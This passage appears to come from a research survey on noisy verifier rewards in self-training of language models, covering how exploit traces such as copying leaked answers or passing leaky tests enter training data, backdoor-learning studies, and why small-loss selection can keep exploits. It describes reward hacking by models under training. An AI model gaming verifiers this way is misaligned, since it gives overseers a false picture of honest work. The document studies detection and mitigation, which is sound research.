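A test of the verifier before training can therefore miss the errors that matter most, because it uses traces from a model that does not yet exploit them. The verifier can also get worse as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's, though this was measured outside reinforcement learning.

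Random errors are not always mild. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards flipped at random, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points in one study, whereas flipping whole groups together at rates of up to 15% left the best result within 2 points of the clean run. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects but not their size.

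### Where honest traces are scarce

Average rates also don't show which prompts the exploits occur on, and this matters for self-training. Suppose a pipeline samples one trace for each of 1,000 prompts, 800 easy and 200 hard. The verifier never rejects an honest solution, and the model uses an exploit only on some of the prompts it cannot solve.

| | Prompts | Honest passes | Exploits that pass | Contamination rate |
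|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 700 | 0 | 0% |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 30 | 4% |

Exploits outnumber honest solutions by three to two on the hard prompts, where the model has most to learn, even though the overall contamination rate is only 4%. $J$ is still high on these prompts, at about 0.83, because the verifier accepts only 30 of 180 bad traces, a false-positive rate of one in six. If the trace is the label of the prompt, this violates Massart's condition, since most labels on the hard prompts are wrong. It also resembles Kearns and Li's construction, in which an adversary defeats the learner by placing a small share of errors on a rare example, though here the errors arise without an adversary.

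The makeup of the next training set depends on the type of verifier error. Suppose that after fine-tuning the model reproduces the kept mixture on hard prompts exactly, so that 80 of its next 200 attempts are honest and 120 are flawed. If the verifier's errors are random, each flawed attempt has an independent one-in-six chance of passing. About 20 of them pass, and the new training set for hard prompts is 80% honest. If the flawed attempts all use the exploit, all 120 pass and the honest share stays at 40%, before counting any growth in exploits over later rounds.

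False positives were similarly concentrated in real data from Zhang's leaky tests. They made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on exercises that an audit had marked as leaky before training, and 2.1% on the rest. The audit checked only 16 samples per exercise from the untrained model against the extra tests. A random spot check of kept traces is much less informative. In the example above, 100 traces drawn at random would include about seven from hard prompts, about four of them exploits.

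## What networks learn first: clean examples, mislabelled examples and shortcuts

Because a random spot check turns up few exploits, a pipeline needs a measurable signal that separates exploit traces from honest ones. Many methods for noisy labels get that signal from the order in which a network learns its training data. Image classifiers tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and random errors later, which researchers call the memorization effect. This effect suggests that an example with a small loss probably has a correct label, a rule that *ChronoSelect* (2025) still treats as fundamental to the field. But the effect depends on the errors having little in common, and exploit traces can share many features.

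### The memorization effect

An early result, from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), seemed to rule out any such order of learning. Standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fitted completely random labels perfectly using the same training settings as for the true labels. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error rate on new images approached 90%, the chance level for ten classes.

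*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. In classical theory, a model performs well on new data when it comes from a simple class of models. A simple class could not have fitted random labels, but the networks' training error on them was close to zero. Regularization, meaning techniques that discourage complicated fits, didn't resolve the puzzle, because in most cases the networks still fitted random labels very well with it switched on.

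Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks that can memorize everything do so on real data. They trained a small network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for one pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the error rates of the examples differed no more than chance would produce. Real data therefore contains patterns that a network learns quickly, which make some examples easy.

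They then corrupted 20% to 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. During this decline, the boundaries between classes became more complex, so tiny changes to an image flipped the prediction more often. Dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

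In *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2020) found the same rise and fall in test accuracy on three image datasets and with several network designs and optimizers. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) randomly flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels.

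### Why correct labels come first

The usual explanation starts with the gradient of each example, which is the direction in parameter space that changes the example's loss fastest. Gradient descent updates the parameters using the sum of these gradients. Chatterjee (2020) argues in *Coherent Gradients* that similar examples have similar gradients, so the sum is largest in directions that many examples share. The parameters therefore change fastest in ways that help many examples at once.

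We can write this for a single example $e$ with gradient $g_e$. One small step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes its loss by about

$$\Delta\ell_e\approx-\alpha\sum_{e'}\langle g_{e'},g_e\rangle ,$$

where the sum runs over all training examples, including $e$ itself. The inner product $\langle g_{e'},g_e\rangle$ is large when two gradients point the same way and zero when they are unrelated. An example that agrees with many others gets help from all of them, while an isolated one gets only its own contribution. Chatterjee compares the two extremes for $m$ examples with gradients of equal length. If the gradients are all unrelated, the total loss falls at a rate proportional to $m$, and if they are identical, at a rate proportional to $m^2$.

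Chatterjee tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with random labels on up to 100% of the examples. In the mixed datasets, the network learned the correctly labelled digits faster than the corrupted ones. With 25% or 50% noise, the correct examples contributed most of the fall in loss at first, and the corrupted ones contributed most once the network had fitted the correct ones. At 75% noise, the corrupted examples contributed more from the start because there were so many of them. Chatterjee describes the difference per example in the first ten steps as only somewhat significant.

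Later measurements support the mechanism. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the gradients of correctly labelled examples agree more than those of corrupted ones, and uses this to explain the small-loss rule. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), likewise says that networks are slow to start learning noisy examples because those examples' gradients counteract each other. Explaining the order of learning doesn't require the broader claim that aligned gradients are why networks perform well on new data. That claim is less secure, and Chatterjee and Zielinski called the connection "complicated" in later work quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022).

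Liu and colleagues proved that the same order occurs in a much simpler model, a linear classifier for two clusters of points centred at $+v$ and $-v$. With probability $\Delta$, a random label replaces the true one. Half of the replacements are right by chance, so the share of wrong labels is $\Delta/2$, which is always below one half. At the start the classifier gives both classes about equal probability, and each point pushes it equally hard. Correctly labelled points push it towards $v$ and wrongly labelled ones push it away, so the average push is

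$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(1-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big)-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\Big]v=\tfrac{1-\Delta}{2}\,v .$$

The push is weaker than with clean labels but is in the right direction. As the classifier fits the correctly labelled points, their gradients shrink, and the gradients of the wrongly labelled points come to dominate. In high dimensions, the classifier has enough directions unrelated to $v$ to memorize each wrong label separately.

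In this two-class model, wrong labels all push the network in the same direction, so they don't cancel each other out. Correct labels have the larger effect only because there are more of them. With many classes, random errors are also scattered across the wrong classes, which separately weakens their effect. Chatterjee uses this scattering to explain why networks can learn even when wrong labels greatly outnumber correct ones, provided there are enough correct ones.

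### The premise that exploits break

The argument for expecting a network to fit correct labels first has three premises:

1. Training moves the parameters fastest in directions that many examples share.
2. Correctly labelled examples share such directions.
3. Mislabelled examples either point in scattered directions or push directly against correct examples that outnumber them.

The first premise follows from adding up gradients, so it holds for any kind of data. The third is an assumption about the noise, and exploits violate it because the same exploit often works on many problems. A model that copies a leaked answer does much the same thing whether the problem is about triangles or probabilities, so training on one such trace should make other such traces more likely.

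Suppose a pipeline keeps 1,000 traces, 900 of them honest and 100 not. For simplicity, assume that all gradients have the same length and that any two are either identical or unrelated. The formula above then gives the relative speed at which the loss on each trace starts to fall.

| Kept traces | Each honest trace | Each bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| Honest traces all alike, bad traces unrelated | 900 | 1 |
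| Honest traces all alike, bad traces share one exploit | 900 | 100 |
| Honest traces of 30 unrelated kinds, bad traces share one exploit | 30 | 100 |

The first row shows the memorization effect. In the last row, the model learns the exploit more than three times as fast as the honest solutions, although the contamination rate is only 10%. Real gradients are messier, and honest traces share features such as notation and arithmetic. But honest solutions to hard problems can be rare and varied, which puts them closer to the last row. The second premise is therefore also weaker for reasoning traces than for photographs.

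A majority of honest traces protects less against learning to copy than a majority of correct labels does in the two-class model. Yao and colleagues included noise that flips 45% of the labels in each class to one particular other class. The errors in each class push training in a common direction, but the 55% of labels that remain correct push directly against it. An honest trace on a prompt with a leaked answer pushes against copying only partly. Training on it makes the honest derivation more probable and other texts, including copied ones, less probable, but its final answer is the same number that the prompt leaks.

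The effect can weaken even when errors have no shared trigger. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and found that networks memorized the human mistakes more easily than synthetic errors at the same noise level. This is probably because people make mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images, so a wrong label often fits something visible in the picture.

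Some exploit traces behave more like random errors. The wrong programs in Zhang's leaky-test experiment, for example, had little in common. A model would have to fit such traces one at a time, so the usual order of learning might hold. The order to expect therefore depends on how many problems an exploit works for, not just on whether a trace is an exploit.

Unlike the image classifiers, a model in self-training also doesn't start from scratch. It wrote the traces itself, so it gives them a fair amount of probability before fine-tuning begins. If the model already tended to use an exploit, the loss on traces that use it could be low from the start.

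The early-learning method of Liu and colleagues illustrates what can go wrong. It adds a term to the training loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1-\langle p_i,t_i\rangle\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the network's current prediction for example $i$, $t_i$ is a target computed from its earlier predictions, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The term falls as the current prediction moves closer to the target, so it holds the network to what it learned early. For random noise this keeps the network on the true labels. If the network learns an exploit early, the same term would hold it to the exploit.

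### Planted triggers

Research on backdoor attacks offers the clearest evidence that networks can learn systematic errors first. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and makes sure they all have the same label, the target class. The trained network works normally on ordinary images but predicts the target class for any image containing the trigger.

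Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell faster for attacks that worked more reliably on the trained network, presumably because the link from trigger to target class is much simpler than the link from a photograph to the object in it.

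Some of the nine attacks leave all labels correct, because they place the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. These attacks most closely resemble exploit traces that end in the right answer, such as a trace that copies a leaked answer. The network can fit the correct label from the trigger without learning to recognise the object. A method that looks only for wrong labels would find nothing to correct.

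Li and colleagues reversed the usual rule and treated the examples with the lowest loss as suspicious. Deleting those examples early in training didn't work. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly only on average, so some keep a high loss, and several attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images. If training runs for longer, many clean images also reach a low loss.

Their method therefore first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images. Whenever the loss on an example drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up, so the loss on clean images tends to stay near 0.5 while the loss on poisoned ones still falls below it. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the network to do badly on them, which breaks the link between trigger and target class. Isolating 1% was enough even when half of the training images were poisoned.

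In *BackdoorBench*, a comparison of 20 attacks and 32 defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) confirmed that networks usually learn poisoned images quickly, but they found exceptions. With BadNets, an attack that places a small patch on each poisoned image, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, although the network eventually learned the backdoor well. Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation, which randomly alters images during training, often damaged the patch. This would explain why Li and colleagues, who trained without augmentation, saw fast learning with BadNets too.

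The speed also depended on the strength of the trigger and the share of poisoned images. Wu and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning against an attack that leaves labels correct. The 500 images it isolated were all poisoned when 10% of the images were poisoned, but none were when the share was 5%. A random pick of 500 images at 5% would have included about 25 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have had a higher loss than most clean ones. One reason for the difference may be that each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at 10% every image in the target class carries the trigger and the network can recognise the class from the trigger alone.

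Wu and colleagues also measured the mechanism directly for one attack, using the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio divides the square of a parameter's average gradient by the gradient's variance across examples, so it is high when examples produce similar gradients. It was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tried, especially early in training. With random label errors, by contrast, correct examples have more similar gradients than mislabelled ones. When only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, the poisoned images still produced similar gradients, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

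### From planted triggers to exploits

Like a backdoor, an exploit is a simple pattern that fits many training examples and competes with a harder, more varied task. Both can leave the labels correct, and both depend on the trigger being present at test time. For example, the model trained on leaked answers failed when Wang and colleagues removed the leak.

There are also several differences:

- An attacker designs the trigger so that a network will learn it easily. Nobody designs most exploits for that purpose, and one that takes many unusual steps, such as finding and editing a scoring program, could be harder to learn than a direct solution.
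- A backdoor leads to one target class. A leaked answer is different for every problem, so the model has to learn to copy rather than to produce a fixed output. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies partly on the fixed target class.
- The share of poisoned images is fixed in advance, while an exploit can take up a growing share of the traces from round to round.
- The image networks started from random parameters, and a language model starts with exploits and honest methods already among its habits.

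The first two differences suggest that an exploit may be slower to learn than a planted trigger. The growing share suggests the opposite, since Wu and colleagues found that networks learn triggers faster when they are spread over more images. Backdoor research shows that the examples a network fits first don't always have clean labels, but it can't be used to predict how fast a language model will learn a particular exploit.

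### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

The most detailed study of learning order in reasoning models is by Yang and colleagues, who studied active wrong keys, whose answers the model sometimes produces, and inactive ones, whose answers it never produces. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by RLVR with wrong keys on half of the problems, and took the model's most common answer to each problem as its prediction. Early in training, accuracy against the true answers rose at a similar rate on problems with correct and wrong keys. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind.

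The comparison is with the true answers, so it does not show that the model fitted wrong keys as quickly as correct ones. The result is closer to what Liu and colleagues saw with images, where the network first predicted the true class even for mislabelled examples. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to shared parameters, through which solving problems with correct keys also improves the model on problems with wrong keys.

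Their theorem makes the conditions explicit. The true answer must start out more probable than the wrong one in the key, and training on correctly keyed problems must help on the rest. The noise rate must also stay below

$$\rho_c=\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much problems with correct keys help the others, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average strengths of the training signal from correct and wrong keys. If the two signals are equally strong and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. An established exploit can violate the first condition, as on the hard prompts in the earlier example, where exploits outnumber honest passes.

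Yang and colleagues use this early phase to repair the keys, in a method called Online Label Refinement. The model trains on the original keys for the first few epochs, five in the best setting. After that, the method replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer meets two conditions. First, its share of the model's attempts must have been rising over the epochs, a sign of growing confidence. Second, it must have been the most common answer in more of the earlier epochs than any other, which screens out answers that lead only briefly.

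With 800 training problems and half of the keys wrong, refinement raised the average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong keys were inactive. The same model scored about as well without refinement when only 10% of the keys were wrong. When the wrong keys were active, refinement raised the average from 35.5% to 41.9%. Across noise rates from 10% to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 points for active keys. For inactive keys, the gains were smallest at the lowest and highest noise rates. At 90% active noise, the refined model scored 25.1%, barely above its 24.8% before training.

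Under 50% active noise, more than 90% of the replacement answers that met both conditions were correct, and dropping either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20 points. The benefit also held with 4,000 training problems, where the average rose from 37.8% to 41.4% for active wrong keys and from 40.5% to 46.1% for inactive ones. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, builds the method into a larger training framework that can save corrections to the stored dataset, so that they carry over to later rounds of training.

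Online Label Refinement corrects wrong answers in the key, so it can't detect an exploit that reaches the right answer. It could make things worse when leaks are unreliable. Suppose most prompts leak the correct answer but a few leak a wrong one. Training rewards copying on most prompts, so the model learns to copy on the rest too. On a prompt with a wrong leak, the leaked answer then steadily gains share and remains the most common answer. Those are the method's two conditions for replacing the key, so it would overwrite a correct key with the leaked answer. Yang and colleagues didn't test this kind of error. They took their active wrong keys from the model's own wrong answers to each problem separately, so no single habit would have produced them all.

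### Models that saturate quickly

The order of learning also differs between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen models with Meta's Llama models under RLVR with very little data, noisy rewards or no answer key. They measured how soon the training reward saturated, meaning it came within 1% of its highest value. These are the results for three models trained on only eight mathematics problems, with gains measured on MATH-500.

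| Model | Steps to saturation | Gain by then (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

The Llama model earned full reward soonest and improved least on new problems. How soon a model saturates doesn't precisely predict how much it improves, since the Qwen model that saturated sooner improved more than the other Qwen model on this benchmark. But the contrast between the Llama and Qwen families recurred on science questions, where the Llama model also saturated first.

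The noisy-reward experiments replaced up to 90% of the answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Wrong keys on 30% of the problems had little effect in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys, while Llama models got worse results from 50% upwards. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose along nearly the same curve whatever the share of wrong keys, so it fitted wrong answers almost as fast as correct ones, although the memorization effect would suggest a clear delay. The wrong answers were probably easy to learn because the model already gave them often, but the Qwen models' wrong keys were made in the same way, so this alone doesn't explain why the Qwen and Llama results differed.

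Rahman and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. On mathematics, the reasoning supported a much smaller share of the Llama model's correct answers than of the Qwen models'. Correct answers without supporting reasoning are exploit traces if the designer meant to reward reasoning, and here they accompanied fast learning. Diverse outputs did not prevent such traces, since the Llama model's solutions were more diverse than the Qwen models'.

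Earlier training can change this tendency. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this preparation, its reward took longer to saturate, its reasoning supported its answers more often, and it improved on new problems in all three settings. Worked solutions without the reasoning steps were much less effective. This is better evidence than the comparison between model families because only the preparation changed.

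A reward that saturates early while held-out accuracy stays flat is therefore a useful warning sign, and checking for it requires no labels for individual traces. But it describes a whole training run, so it can't identify which traces to remove. It also has other causes. For example, a model can memorize the answers to eight problems without learning an exploit that would work on a ninth.

### When models fit exploit traces

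None of these studies tracked the loss on exploit traces and honest traces separately while a language model trained on both. Li and colleagues measured the loss separately for poisoned images. Rahman and colleagues tracked the share of correct answers with supporting reasoning, which doesn't separate exploits from other kinds of poor reasoning. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, models adopted approximate answers early in training, but the experiments tracked what the models produced under RLVR, not how well they fitted a fixed set of traces.

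Leaked answers would make a direct test fairly simple, because replacing the leaked answer with a wrong number identifies the traces that depend on it. An experimenter could fine-tune a model on a mixture of honest traces and traces that copy the leaked answer, and record the loss on each group at every step. The two groups may start at different losses, so comparing how much each loss falls would be more informative than comparing their levels.

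The experimenter should keep some honest and some copied traces out of the training set. If copied traces behave like random label errors, the model will fit the ones it trains on without getting better at predicting the held-out ones. If they share a direction, the loss on the held-out copied traces will also fall, and the experimenter could compare that fall with the one on held-out honest traces to see which habit the model learns first.

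## Selecting the traces with the smallest loss

Small-loss selection uses the memorization effect to filter training data by skipping examples whose loss is still high partway through training. This is more complicated for reasoning traces than for photographs, because the model that computes the loss also wrote the traces.

### The rule and its schedule

Han and colleagues apply the rule to each small batch of training data, over many epochs (passes through the dataset). In epoch $T$ it works as follows:

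1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch under the current network.
2. Keep the fraction $R(T)$ of examples with the smallest losses.
3. Update the network on those examples only.

Skipped examples stay in the dataset, so they can return in a later epoch if their loss falls relative to the others. The fraction follows a schedule,

$$R(T)=1-\tau\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right),$$

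where $\tau$ is the noise rate and $T_k$ is 10 epochs. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the rule starts by using all the data, keeps 77.5% after five epochs and 55% from the tenth epoch on. Using all the data at first is fairly safe because the network has not yet begun to memorize errors.

The rule needs the noise rate as an input. Han and colleagues assume it is known or can be estimated from a validation set. They varied $\tau$ on handwritten digits, using their two-network version of the rule, with 45% of the labels in each class flipped to one other class. Accuracy was 66.7% when they dropped half the number of examples implied by the noise rate, 87.6% when they dropped the full number, and 97.9% when they dropped 25% more than the full number. It fell to 69.5% when they dropped 50% more than the full number, probably because too little training data remained. Yao and colleagues found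 that randomly chosen schedules barely improve on training with all the data.

The benefit also depends on the type of label error. Han and colleagues tested a single-network version, self-paced MentorNet, on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy from 48.9% to 71.1% when half of the labels were wrong at random, but only from 49.5% to 58.1% when 45% of the labels in each class were switched to one other class.

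A variant replaces the fixed fraction with a statistical model of the losses. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) fits a mixture of two beta distributions, one for clean examples and one for noisy ones. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses two Gaussian distributions instead. The probability that example $i$ is clean is $w_i=p(g\mid\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss and $g$ is the component with the smaller mean. If $w_i$ falls below a threshold, usually 0.5, *DivideMix* discards the label but still uses the image.

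The mixture worked poorly when label errors followed a pattern, such as deer labelled as horses. With 40% noise of this kind, most examples had a loss near zero after ten epochs, so the mixture could not separate the clean examples from the mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues spread the losses out by penalizing confident predictions during those first epochs.

### What the loss of a trace measures

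The loss of a trace $a$ on a prompt $x$ is its negative log-likelihood, a sum over its tokens:

$$\ell(x,a)=-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t}).$$

A photograph's label comes from an annotator, so the loss measures how far the network's prediction is from a label that the network didn't produce. In self-training, the model sampled the trace from nearly the same distribution $\pi_\theta$ that scores it, so before fine-tuning starts, the loss measures only how likely the model was to write that text. The verifier doesn't change the ranking among the accepted traces for a prompt, because removing the rejected ones raises the probability of all the others by the same factor. A small loss therefore means that a trace is typical for this model, whether or not its reasoning is valid.

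Splitting the loss into two parts shows how an exploit can get a small one. Let $k$ be the approach that a trace takes, such as deriving the answer or copying it. Then

$$\ell(x,a)=-\log P(k\mid x)-\log P(a\mid k,x).$$

The first term is large when the model rarely takes that approach. The second term grows with the length of the text and is large when the text is hard to predict even if we know the approach.

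Suppose a model derives the answer half of the time, in 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.3 each. Choosing to derive adds 0.7 (−ln 0.5) to the total loss, and the tokens add 120. The model also copies a leaked answer one time in a hundred, in 40 tokens with the same average loss. Choosing to copy adds 4.6, and the tokens add 12. The exploit therefore has a total loss of 16.6, compared with 120.7 for the derivation, even though the model rarely uses it. Without a correction for length, small-loss selection mostly selects short traces.

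Dividing by length removes the advantage of being short. The average loss per token is about 0.30 for the derivation and 0.42 for the exploit, so the rule now selects the derivation. (Perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is, is the exponential of this average and gives the same ranking.) But an exploit that works on many problems tends to use the same phrases each time, and length normalization still favors such stereotyped text. If the tokens in those phrases have a loss of only 0.1 each, the exploit's average falls to 0.22 and the rule selects it again.

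A rule against short traces would not solve this, because the leaked-answer exploits include full derivations and honest solutions can be short. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that all the models it examined used fewer tokens on problems they answered correctly than on those they got wrong.

Hard problems cause the opposite error. *Manifold DivideMix* (2023) points out that correctly labelled images from hard classes can have high losses, which skews selection towards easy classes, especially early in training. An honest solution to a hard problem may need a step that the model rarely takes, so it can also have a high loss and look like noise.

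### Ten traces, worked twice

The following invented batch contains ten accepted traces, eight honest and two exploits, so the contamination rate is 20% and the rule should eventually keep eight. The losses are averages per token. In the first case, the exploits are rare and unlike the model's usual writing. In the second, the model produces them routinely.

| Traces | Losses if the exploit is rare | Losses if the exploit is a habit |
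|---|---|---|
| Five honest, easy problems | 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.29 | 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.29 |
| Three honest, hard problems | 0.38, 0.41, 0.46 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.46 |
| Two exploits, hard problems | 0.62, 0.71 | 0.12, 0.14 |

When the exploit is rare, the two largest losses belong to the exploits. The rule drops them and keeps every honest trace.

When the exploit is a habit, the two largest losses are 0.41 and 0.46, both from honest solutions to hard problems. The rule drops these two traces and keeps both exploits, so the contamination rate rises from 20% to 25%. On the hard problems, where one honest trace and two exploits remain, it rises from 40% to 67%. Keeping only five traces would do more harm, because both exploits and three solutions to easy problems would remain. The contamination rate would be 40%, with no honest solution to a hard problem.

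Training on the kept traces then further lowers the loss on the exploits, so the rule is more likely to select them again. Li and colleagues describe the same feedback for images, which they call confirmation bias. Once a mislabelled example enters the clean set, the network fits the wrong label and the example's loss stays low.

### Methods that distrust a small loss

Research on shortcuts in image classification led to the opposite rule. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not in general, such as water in the background of boat photographs.

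Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit. A network trained to recognise the digit got 50.3% right on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images without the link. A network trained on the same linked images to recognise the colour instead scored 99.97%. The link reduced accuracy only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the task. In that case, the loss on images that fitted the shortcut fell quickly to zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first.

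Their method trains two networks side by side. The first learns the shortcut on purpose, using the generalized cross-entropy loss

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so examples that the network already fits well count for more. The second network uses the ordinary loss but gives each example the weight

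$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the ordinary losses of the first and second networks on that example. If the losses are 0.05 and 0.5, the weight is 0.09. If they are 3 and 0.5, it is 0.86. The second network therefore learns mainly from examples that the shortcut doesn't explain.

With 99.5% of the training images fitting the shortcut, this raised accuracy on unlinked images from 35.3% to 63.4%. The deliberate amplification was essential. When 99% of the images fit the shortcut, Nam and colleagues reached 74.0% accuracy with it, but only 49.9% when the first network used the ordinary loss.

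Earlier researchers designed the generalized cross-entropy loss for noisy labels, because it favours easy, clean examples and slows the memorization of hard, noisy ones. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) also uses it to capture a shortcut. In that paper's dataset, a network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise where the X-ray came from. The loss favours whatever is easy to learn, which can be either the task or the shortcut, depending on the data.

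In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used a simpler design. They trained an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and listed the training examples it got wrong. Then they trained a new network on the full dataset, with each listed example repeated several times. In one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. For waterbirds on land, the group that ordinary training handled worst, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The list included 87.5% of the training images in that group. Most of the listed images came from other groups, but waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

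Applied to traces, either method would give little weight to a habitual exploit and more weight to the unusual honest solutions that small-loss selection drops. Nam and colleagues assume that the shortcut gets some training examples wrong. If every prompt leaks the correct answer, copying it always gives the right final answer, so no final answer meets that condition. Honest derivations still meet it when the whole trace is the label, because a model that relies on copying would not predict their text.

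These methods do harm when label errors are random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples have random wrong labels, and the first network's predictions disagree with all 100 of those labels and with the correct labels of 50 hard examples. If the second network trains on each of these 150 examples 20 times and on the other 850 once, wrong labels make up 2,000 of its 3,850 training examples, which raises their share from 10% to 52%.

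### Why the losses cannot show which rule to use

Two simple rules and a combination of them give these results on the ten traces:

| Rule | If the exploit is rare | If the exploit is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the two largest losses | 8 honest, 0 exploits | 6 honest, 2 exploits |
| Drop the two smallest losses | 6 honest, 2 exploits | 8 honest, 0 exploits |
| Drop two at each end | 6 honest, 0 exploits | 6 honest, 0 exploits |

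Dropping the traces with the highest and lowest losses removes the exploits in either case, but it also removes two honest traces. It misses any exploit with a middling loss, and an exploit that spreads from round to round will have one at some point, because its loss starts high and ends low.

A better statistical model of the losses doesn't remove the difficulty. If $c$ is the contamination rate, the losses that a pipeline observes have the distribution

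$$f(\ell)=(1-c)\,f_{\text{good}}(\ell)+c\,f_{\text{bad}}(\ell).$$

Only $f$ is observed, not its parts. If $f$ has a low-loss group and a high-loss group, the observed losses are the same whether the low-loss group contains the good traces or the bad ones. DivideMix assumes that the group with the smaller mean is clean. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) estimates difficulty separately from cleanliness, but also treats the component with the smaller mean as clean. *BadLabel* (2023) measures how fast a mixture model converges and takes slow convergence as a sign that clean and noisy labels are indistinguishable, but fast convergence would still not identify which group is bad.

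Knowing that exploits are a minority helps only if one group contains the honest traces and the other contains the exploits. In the second version of the ten-trace batch, the hard honest solutions could form the smaller group, with the exploits and easy solutions in the larger one.

The missing information has to come from outside the losses. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing whether the shortcut in the data is the easier thing to learn. Liu and colleagues choose their settings using a validation set with each image labeled for both bird and background. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group was only 62.5%. Using just 119 labeled validation images gave 86.9%, about the same as the full set. But someone had to know that the background was the shortcut before they could label it.

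### Likelihood-based selection of reasoning traces

Recent work on reasoning models has selected for both high and low likelihood. *OPERA* (2026) builds training traces in which a model reconsiders its own steps. Each time it does so, the model writes several candidate continuations, and the method keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, on the grounds that the most probable continuation is also logically consistent. This applies the small-loss assumption to single steps, and it fails when the most probable continuation is a guess or a jump to a remembered answer.

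*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) selects difficult and diverse traces instead. It identifies difficult traces by their losses on the first 100 tokens, computed with a slightly perturbed copy of the model. On medical and mathematical problems, models fine-tuned on the selected traces scored up to 1.7% higher than those trained with other selection methods. Preferring difficult traces keeps the hard honest solutions that small-loss selection would drop, but it would also keep rare exploits.

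Final accuracy isn't a measure of how many selected traces were valid, because selecting likely traces can raise accuracy for another reason. *Hint Tuning* compared training a model on its own traces with training it on traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the model learned markedly better from its own. It attributes this to differences in notation, level of abstraction and detail, which force the model to change its style while it learns the task. *Shape of Thought* (2025) is subtitled "When Distribution Matters More than Correctness in Reasoning Tasks". A likelihood filter could therefore improve a model by choosing text in a familiar style, without removing any invalid reasoning.

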